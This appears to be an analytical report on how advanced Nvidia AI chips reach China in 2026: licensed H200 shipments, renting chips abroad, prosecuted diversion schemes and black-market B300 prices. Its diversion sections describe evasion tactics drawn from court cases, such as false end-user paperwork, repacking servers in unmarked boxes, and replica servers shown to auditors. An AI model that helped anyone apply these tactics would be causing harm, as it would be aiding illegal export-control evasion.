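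Hong Kong cannot power the H200 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so ByteDance's remaining 90,000 chips would draw up to about 63 megawatts, not counting the rest of each server or the cooling. Other companies would also be looking for space and electricity in the same crowded city.

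The 10,000 chips that got through together have the arithmetic speed of about 67,000 H20s and could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 12 days. Companies now train larger models than V3, so the shipment eases a shortage of training chips without ending it.

### How many H200s arrived

*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July 2026 that the number of H200s shipped to China was "trivial". Records the committee released in November show that the bureau had nonetheless licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Almost 580,000 of them were Nvidia's, according to a Washington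 Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). If all of these were H200s and Nvidia kept to the cap, it must have shipped at least 1.16 million to US customers.

The published figures describe different stages of a purchase, and only the last row of the table counts chips that companies on the mainland could use.

| Stage | Number | Period | Source |
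|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips licensed by Washington | Over 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Nvidia's part of that total | Almost 580,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 | Political Wire |
| H200s that Beijing might admit | Possibly under 200,000 | July 2026 | The Straits Times |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 | AsiaOne |
| H200s received on the mainland by ByteDance and Tencent | About 10,000 each | By mid-August 2026 | Deccan Chronicle |

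Deliveries picked up after August. In its results that month, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China for the following quarter, although it had begun shipping H200s there, as *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) noted. But in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. By early November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to one of Reuters' sources, and small quantities had also come in through intermediaries.

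The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even at $20,000 each, which is probably too low, they would have cost $12 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion, enough for at most about 120,000. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the chips, in which case Nvidia might not yet have recorded them as sales. Reuters' two sources may instead have been counting chips that Washington had licensed, since 600,000 is close to the 580,000 in the committee's records. Nvidia's revenue is firmer evidence and suggests that the company sold roughly 100,000 H200s, of which perhaps half had reached the mainland.

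Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, said on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusal to admit the chips in bulk would be enough to explain the halt, but Nvidia was also under pressure at home. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, told analysts that national security was making major changes in the company's market, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

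Two days after the announcement, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had been pressing his staff for months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of the report's three sources said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. The committee's records end in May, and the bureau cleared more companies afterwards. They included ZTE Kangxun, part of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the server maker Maginfra, according to Forkast. The total that Washington has licensed is therefore probably well above 879,000. More licences made little difference to mainland supply while Beijing was holding back chips that Washington had already approved.

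Congress may make US licences harder to get. All four Chinese companies that the House committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the committee approved 42–2 in January, would give Congress 30 days to block a particular licence. Forkast reported in July that a Senate committee had attached the bill to the annual defence bill. If it becomes law, selling an H200 to ByteDance will still require approval from the bureau and Beijing, and Congress will also be able to block the sale.

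### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

A Chinese company can avoid needing either permission by using chips in another country over the internet. US controls apply mainly to the export of the chip itself. If a Malaysian company lawfully buys Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia and rents them to a customer in Beijing, no Chinese company owns the chips and none enter China, so the Chinese government has no import to refuse. The customer can use Blackwell chips that the US would not license for sale to China.

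Renting chips abroad suits training better than inference. A company can send its training data abroad once, run the job for weeks and bring back the finished model. Serving users in China from abroad is less attractive, because every request has to travel out of the country and back, and Chinese law restricts the transfer of personal data abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres across Southeast Asia, and that the practice had grown since the H20 restriction in April. Rental therefore relieves the same shortage as the H200 approvals, but companies still need chips inside China to serve their users.

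Renting abroad also makes China's computing power harder to count. A Chinese company may be the only user of a rented cluster in Malaysia, but the cluster does not appear in Chinese import figures or in counts of chips in China.

This route began to narrow in late 2026, when Nvidia set the first limit. It now requires partners that rent out its chips abroad to meet a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The effect depends on whether the quota applies to the number of customers or to the capacity they rent. If it applies to capacity, a provider with 10,000 chips could rent at most 4,900 to Chinese companies, which would rule out a data centre built for one large Chinese tenant. If it applies to the number of customers, a provider could sign up many small non-Chinese ones and still rent most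 of its chips to ByteDance.

Downing adds that the other lawful source, cards weak enough not to need a licence, was also running short. Both shortages came in the same month that Nvidia stopped shipping the H200.

The US government may add its own limits. In late October, White House officials gave congressional staff their views on export controls that Congress was considering for its annual package of policy legislation, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. Members of Congress have also proposed extending the controls to remote access, which would remove the legal basis for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad.

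CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some had then leased or sold them to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Buying the chips within the United States requires no export licence, because a domestic sale is not an export. Once the chips leave the country, whether the seller needs a licence depends on the destination and on who owns the company receiving them, and a buyer can lie about both.

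## How restricted chips are diverted to China

For most of 2026 a US exporter needed no licence to sell Nvidia's newest chips to a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Malaysia, but had no realistic chance of getting a licence to sell them to a Chinese one. In diversion, a company that is allowed to buy the chips orders them, and someone passes them on to a company that is not. Since 2025 prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought cases over suspected diversion. Defendants have admitted only a small part of what prosecutors allege, and most of the rest has not been proven.

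### The stages of a diversion

Diverting AI chips requires a buyer outside China with a plausible reason to want them. A cloud company fits well because it buys servers by the thousand and rents them out, so a very large order from one is not suspicious in itself. A list of Chinese customers is not suspicious in itself either, since many cloud companies in Southeast Asia openly rent chips to Chinese customers. The buyer's real owners can also be hard to identify. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, lists opaque corporate ownership among the means by which restricted chips reach China.

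Nvidia sells its chips to companies that build them into servers, so the buyer usually deals with a server maker. Nvidia may never meet the final customer, and the server maker learns about the customer mainly from the customer's documents. The server maker's sales staff also have an interest in closing the sale. In two of the cases below, prosecutors accuse a supplier's employees of taking part in the deception.

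The servers then pass through a third country, as legitimate shipments of electronics also do. US officials have no power to search warehouses there and need the local government's help, which may still not establish where the servers went. In March 2025, Singapore was investigating a suspected fraud involving servers that had been sent on to Malaysia. Its law minister, K. Shanmugam, said "we do not know for certain at this point" whether they had stayed there (Fortune, 2025).

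Someone along the route misrepresents the user or the goods. The papers may list a company that will never use the servers, or the packaging may hide the contents. A customs officer who opens the box sees an ordinary-looking server, and only the type of chip inside makes the shipment illegal.

US investigators cannot inspect the Chinese data centre after delivery, and Chinese law does not punish the buyer. Their evidence therefore comes mostly from messages, payments and shipping records from before delivery. It is often easier to show that a server is missing from where its owner claimed to keep it than to show that it is in China.

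### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to unlawfully divert advanced US AI technology. All three were connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds AI servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the government's account.

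Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which the charges call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. To get the orders past Supermicro's internal approval, the defendants and the executives prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had a licence to export the servers there.

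Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often confuse the value of the servers bought with the value of those allegedly diverted.

In March prosecutors did not say how much of the remaining $2 billion or so of servers reached China. They said the scheme sent "massive quantities" of servers there, and that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone. At typical prices $510 million buys about 1,900 eight-chip servers, so thousands of replicas would suggest that somewhat more than $510 million worth was missing. But an FBI official quoted in the same announcement spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would suggest less. In December prosecutors described a scheme to divert over $2.5 billion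 of servers, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Not all of those servers necessarily arrived. The safest reading is that prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers actually reached China and suspect several times as much.

Either sum buys a lot of computing power. Another buyer, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, imported 136,000 chips for $4.6 billion, according to customs records cited by Crypto News Navigator. That is about $34,000 a chip, including its share of the server. At that price, $510 million buys about 15,000 chips, around 50% more than the number of H200s ByteDance had lawfully received on the mainland by August 2026.

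A rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 may explain the timing. It would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world, and the Trump administration did not announce until May that it would not enforce the rule. Anyone moving servers through Southeast Asia that April therefore had reason to hurry, much as lawful buyers of the H20 had hurried a few weeks earlier.

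Prosecutors say that the defendants displayed the replicas in a rented warehouse for an audit by Supermicro in August 2025, and later used some of them for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. Inspectors who count servers and compare serial numbers can miss such a substitution, but switching on a few machines would expose it.

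In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that the fourth count was obstruction of justice and that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027.

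On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly financed purchases and coordinated shipments to China. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors told reporters that he also used his own companies to hide who the orders were for, and that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

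Liaw has pleaded not guilty, while Chang and Shao are fugitives. Sun's plea establishes his guilt and makes it harder to argue that no conspiracy existed, but it does not bind Liaw or settle how many servers reached China.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for evading its compliance process. One of the three co-founded the company and sat on its board. A commentator in Fortune (2026) called the scheme sophisticated and said the company's compliance staff had apparently missed it. According to DIGITIMES, Nvidia responded to the March charges by saying that strict compliance was a top priority and that it does not service diverted products. By December it was cooperating with the government and examining possible export-control violations, and it had delayed its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

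### Megaspeed

Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asia and rents them to customers including Alibaba. Customs records list 136,000 chips arriving in Malaysia and Indonesia between the company's launch in 2023 and November 2025. More than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Large imports are consistent with lawful rental, and a spokesperson said that Megaspeed's services were permitted cloud activity.

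Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China because some of the chips it imported seem to be missing. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests the company's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. This doesn't show that the chips went to China, since some of them could be in Indonesia, in storage or with another lawful owner.

The December indictment comes closer to showing it, because prosecutors say they have messages in which Shao and Liaw discussed the diversion of servers and referred to a Megaspeed owner. Supermicro says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. If so, anyone ordering Supermicro servers for Megaspeed after that had to use another name, as prosecutors say Shao did. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that it has procedures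 for complying with US export controls.

In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of issuing a joint statement about an open investigation, which concerned Megaspeed and had begun in 2024. US officials visited the company in Singapore with local law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They also interviewed Alice Huang, then a senior figure there, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that year, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Huang and barred her from returning to the country. Investigations continue.

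The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). American companies now need a licence to sell technology to Megaspeed (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, 2026). Nvidia and Supermicro had both stopped selling to it by the end of 2025, so the listing came too late to stop most of its direct purchases. The listing may have more effect on its affiliates, which include Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary.

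Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has consistently played down the problem. In May 2026 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. In early December, days before the new indictment, he told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. That may be true of what he personally saw, but Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed the year before, which suggests that it already considered the risk serious.

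### Cases in Taiwan, California and Texas

Taiwan's main case involves far fewer chips than the Supermicro case, but they are more advanced. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung brought charges over 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 reached China, some through Indonesia and Japan, while officials seized the other 56 at Taiwan's border, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026). At eight chips per server, those 74 would have held about 590 B300s, with the arithmetic speed of some 1,300 H100s.

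Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight defendants, including a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two Supermicro sales managers and the head of Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor. The Korea Times counts nine. The charges are still allegations. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the core figure and want a five-year sentence, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), which describes this as the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over chip smuggling.

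The FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small technology supplier near Los Angeles called EarthMade Computer, in California on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government.

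*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes alleged smuggling through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Lui allegedly bought 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million in a single order. EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods rather than pay for them, so payments of that size should have stood out to a bank or an auditor, but the arrest came about two years after the last payment. Lui is charged with conspiring to break export-control law, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. No court has tested the allegations.

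In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Department of Justice, Hsu and others knowingly exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. US authorities seized more than $50 million of chips in the wider investigation, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty to conspiring with staff of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. According to The Wire China, the scheme involved around 7,000 chips, while leading AI companies train their models on hundreds of thousands.

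The table converts sums of money into chips at $34,000 each, except in the Texas case, where the count is The Wire China's.

| Case | What the figure counts | Approximate chips | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $510 million of servers sent to China in about three weeks | 15,000 | Alleged; one defendant has admitted conspiracy |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers bought by Company-1 | 74,000 | Alleged; share that reached China unknown |
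| Megaspeed | Imports into Malaysia and Indonesia | 136,000 | Customs records; company not charged |
| Taiwan | 74 servers that reached China | 590 | Alleged |
| Lui | Over $300 million of servers | 9,000 | Alleged |
| Hsu | At least $160 million, including failed attempts | 7,000 | Admitted |

The rows can't be added up to get the number of diverted chips, because the $510 million is part of the $2.5 billion, some of the Supermicro servers may have been for Megaspeed, and most of Megaspeed's chips may never have left Southeast Asia. Only one row is based on an admission of the whole scheme, and it is among the smallest.

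### Enforcement and its limits

Until November 2026, the US government did not review most sales of advanced chips to Southeast Asia in advance. It relied on sellers to check their customers and on its own officials to inspect some buyers afterwards.

Sellers are poorly placed to prevent diversion, because they lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away. The Taiwanese case shows that prevention also depends on individual employees. Company staff must carry out an on-site check of any customer who wants more than eight high-end AI servers, according to a prosecutors' document described by PBS. This check offers little protection if the people responsible for the sale are involved in the scheme, as the prosecutors allege. US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Nvidia's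 general counsel in June 2026 to ask for the evidence behind Huang's denial that any diversion had taken place.

Nvidia refuses to service diverted chips, which makes them more trouble to own, but they still work. The company can withhold service only when it recognises that a customer has diverted chips.

Inspections by officials come late and take a lot of work. Seventeen months passed between the visit to Megaspeed and its blacklisting. The delay gave anyone holding diverted chips more time to move them, though an investigation can justify some delay because blacklisting a company warns it that officials are watching. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the Commerce Department's handling of restrictions on the company. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe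 Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation.

C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Stopping them all would have taken 50 separate interventions and blocked about 400 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a limited staff and can do more by investigating one buyer the size of Company-1. Small traders are therefore less likely to be caught, although their shipments add little to China's capacity for training large models.

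Foreign law also limits enforcement, because a shipment that breaks US export rules may be legal in the country it passes through. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged the defendants with breach of trust, forgery and embezzlement, and Singapore's 2025 investigation concerned fraud. These are crimes against the supplier, who received false information about the buyer. If nobody deceived the supplier, local police may have no case. According to The Next Web, the European Union's export list does not cover the trade. In the United States, conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, but that is little threat to defendants who stay beyond the reach of US authorities, as Chang and Shao have.

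The US government's main response is a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). All of these countries but Brazil either appear in the cases above or were locations of companies blacklisted that month. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports them, so an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

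Under the new rule, officials can question a buyer before the chips leave, when refusing a sale is much easier than tracing servers afterwards. They will still depend on what the applicant tells them, and a front company that could satisfy Supermicro's compliance staff may also satisfy a licensing officer. Diversion may also shift to countries outside the five, such as India and Japan, which have both served as transit countries. The bureau published the rule three days after making its text public, too quickly for most buyers to rush in new orders, although some shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period.

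The rule also restricts the lawful rental of chips abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects it to bring much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B300s, far less than a company needs to train a leading model. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Operators must count linked sites together, so a Chinese customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading a job across them.

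## The resale market inside China: sellers, prices and buyers

Once a restricted server reaches mainland China, someone has to sell it, install it and keep it running without Nvidia's help. Much of this happens openly, because Chinese law does not forbid the sale. The number of chips sold, their prices and their final users are hard to establish.

### From Hong Kong to the data centre

*倒卖B300*, an October 2026 investigation by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), describes the trade in servers that hold eight B300 chips. The importer is usually a company outside the mainland, and the diverted servers are stored in Hong Kong warehouses before crossing the border. One dealer who visited three warehouses there in September counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers.

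The dealer was helping a Shenzhen company buy four servers with AMD chips, which the United States also restricts. His partners planned to take the buyer's yuan, pay the seller in dollars and bring the servers over the border. The deal first stalled over tax, because China charges 13 per cent on such imports and the seller would cover only 10. Then the partners could not get the dollars out of their account. A mainland trading company took over the payment and customs work and took a share of the money, and the dealer earned nothing. A server can therefore leave a US ally illegally and enter China as a taxed import. Other sellers disguise their goods, and the magazine warns that a broker who helps them could be an accomplice to smuggling under Chinese law.

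Brokers own no servers and earn fees by introducing buyers to sellers, while the large profits go to the transit companies abroad. Sellers keep their distance from strangers by dealing through brokers, because it is hard to tell a customer from a competitor or an informer. One broker flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that 1,000 B300 servers were in stock there. He found 40 or 50 other brokers waiting at the hotel where the owner was supposedly staying. His fee would have been about $5,000 a server, or 0.2 per cent of the price, but he didn't close a sale in two months.

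Some chips pass through a server assembler. Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions* describes a student who packed six Nvidia cards among personal belongings in Singapore in 2023 and took them to China. Loose cards like these have to be installed in a server before anyone can use them, and the finished server can pass for a local product. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, found procurement records in which American chips were disguised inside "domestic" Chinese systems. By 2025 dealers were advertising complete servers in Supermicro and ASUS boxes, so buyers of those servers did not need an assembler.

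The last buyer is often a data centre that rents the chips out, so the company that uses a smuggled chip may never have bought one. A former investment banker told 财经杂志 that she and some friends built such a centre in the province of Guizhou in 2025, with about 512 H200 servers, 128 H100 servers and 64 B300 servers. At eight chips per server, that is about 5,600 chips, none of which the United States allowed into China that year. One large internet company rents all of them, and she said the centre was running at full load. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters, attribute such arrangements to fear of US sanctions, which leads many Chinese technology companies to avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books.

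### Repairs without Nvidia

In July 2025 Nvidia called data centres built from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year*. Nvidia does not service diverted chips, so when one fails, its owner has to find another repairer, buy a replacement at the market price or do without. But Nvidia has an interest in making smuggling look futile, and buyers who pay several times the US price evidently think the chips are worth it.

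Independent repair shops do some of the work that Nvidia refuses to do. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) reports on visits to shops in China that salvage working parts from dead circuit boards and rebuild cards by hand, sometimes with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. One technician treated removing a chip from its board and replacing the solder beneath it as routine. The shops repair graphics cards generally, including some that the United States restricts, and do not specialise in smuggled goods.

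Refurbished chips go mainly into inference. Vendors rebuild old A100s and H100s for companies that want to run models cheaply, according to Notebookcheck's *China’s AI boom runs on refurbished Nvidia GPUs as export limits bite*, which mentions some concern about reliability. Unreliable chips do less damage in inference than in training, where one failure can hold up a whole cluster. Nvidia's refusal to provide support therefore hampers training, the main target of US controls, more than inference.

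### How journalists measured the trade

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips online. Its reporters contacted 25 of them directly, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Buyers could usually get chips within weeks, and Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024) described the quantities as enough for a start-up or a small research institute but not for a technology giant.

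A month later the New York Times article *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, by Swanson and Fu, described larger deals. For the wider investigation, reporters interviewed more than 85 officials, executives and analysts, checked corporate records and visited companies in three Chinese cities. They found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One vendor in Shenzhen said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another said he had recently shipped servers containing more than 2,000 chips from Hong Kong, and showed photographs and a message arranging the delivery for $103 million.

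The number of sellers shows that restricted chips were easy to find, but it is weak evidence of volume. Several brokers may be offering the same chips, as with the 40 who waited outside one hotel for the same owner, so the 70 advertisements may represent far fewer than 70 separate stocks. Order sizes are better evidence, though most rest on a seller's word. The $103 million deal is better supported than the others because the reporters saw some of the paperwork.

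The Financial Times reported stronger evidence in July 2025, drawn from sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. It concluded that sellers had moved at least $1 billion of restricted chips into China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. From May, distributors sold B200s to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, a little over half of them B200s, and attributes nearly $400 million of the sales to one seller, Gate of the Era.

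Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of diversion. Supermicro and ASUS, whose logos appeared on boxes in the advertisements, denied knowing how their products got there, and the newspaper did not accuse them of involvement, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Some of the sales may overlap with the alleged Supermicro scheme, so adding the two sums could count those sales twice.

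### Prices

In the large deals of 2024, a restricted chip cost roughly $50,000, including its share of the server. The $103 million order came to no more than $51,500 a chip, about twice what Epoch AI thinks the manufacturer charged. In another deal, a broker sold 4,800 H100s for $230 million, or $48,000 each, when the manufacturer's price was about $37,500. Smaller buyers could pay less. The complete eight-chip servers that the Wall Street Journal found cost around $300,000, or $37,500 a chip.

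The B300 has the fullest price record. The table covers only eight-chip servers. Yuan prices are converted at 6.8 to the dollar until June 2026 and 6.7 afterwards. The last column divides the Chinese price by the US price, which was about $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 in 2026.

| Date | Terms | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of US price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Not stated | 4 million yuan | $0.6 million | 1.2 | Pan and colleagues |
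| April 2026 | Not stated | 7 million yuan | $1.0 million | 1.9 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | Not stated | Over 8 million yuan | $1.2 million | 2.1 | 快科技 |
| Early August 2026 | Delivery in 8 to 12 weeks | 9.06 million yuan | $1.35 million | 2.5 | 财经杂志 |
| 8 September 2026 | Delivery in 4 to 8 weeks | 10.3 million yuan | $1.5 million | 2.8 | 财经杂志 |
| September 2026 | In stock | Over 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
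| 10 October 2026 | In stock | Over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
| Early November 2026 | Not stated | – | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | Not stated | – | Up to $3.4 million | 6.2 | Ferreira |

The June price comes from 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), which puts the US price nearer $400,000, so its markup is larger. The November peak comes from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). A few days later, 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026) gave a price of $3 million, but resellers in Shenzhen said they had no B300s left and that buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or A100s.

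A full rack of Nvidia's newest systems holds 72 chips, although headlines sometimes call these smaller servers racks. Smugglers reportedly prefer eight-chip servers because they are easier to hide, but at least one full rack seems to have reached China. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found restricted chips at a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed, and traced one GB300 rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte.

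### What moves the markup

In late 2025 a B300 server cost only about a fifth more in China than in the United States, although Washington banned the chip and hardly any H20s were entering lawfully. Smugglers must have been bringing in enough to hold the price down. Then Washington tightened enforcement, prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder in March, and Taiwan and Malaysia opened investigations. By the end of April the Chinese price had nearly doubled. The four industry sources who spoke to Pan and colleagues attributed the rise to the crackdown on smuggling, and also mentioned strong Chinese demand. But while the smuggling routes were open, higher demand would have drawn in more servers, and the US price had risen by only a tenth.

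Enforcement explains the summer price rise less well. The price of a server in stock rose from about 8 million yuan in June to over 15 million in September, but the main new enforcement case, in Taiwan, involved only 130 servers. Speculation probably contributed. 财经杂志 describes restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners rushing into a trade that many of them barely understood.

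Broken contracts also pushed up the price of servers in stock. Under the September contract in the table, the seller owed a penalty of 5 per cent for late delivery and 30 per cent for selling the servers to somebody else. A seller who had agreed to a price of 7 million yuan but could now get 13 million from another buyer would still come out 3.9 million ahead after paying the 2.1 million penalty. One broker said that every server in stock came from a broken contract. The most-quoted prices therefore come from a thin market, and a buyer willing to wait and risk a default could agree a price about a third lower.

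Older chips became more expensive too. An A100 server went from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by mid-2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. A single RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, rose from 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in about half a year. New generations normally make old ones cheaper, but only if buyers can get the new ones. In China, when one chip ran short, buyers turned to the next best, which then ran short too. Traders were even modifying gaming cards for inference.

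The US rule of November 2026 pushed B300 prices up inside China and down outside it. Chinese companies that could no longer rent B300s abroad looked for them at home. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers outside China began offering thousands of B300s, many meant for data centres that had planned to serve Chinese customers. The rule made smuggling harder but much more lucrative. A smuggler who could still get one $550,000 server into Shenzhen stood to gross almost $2.5 million.

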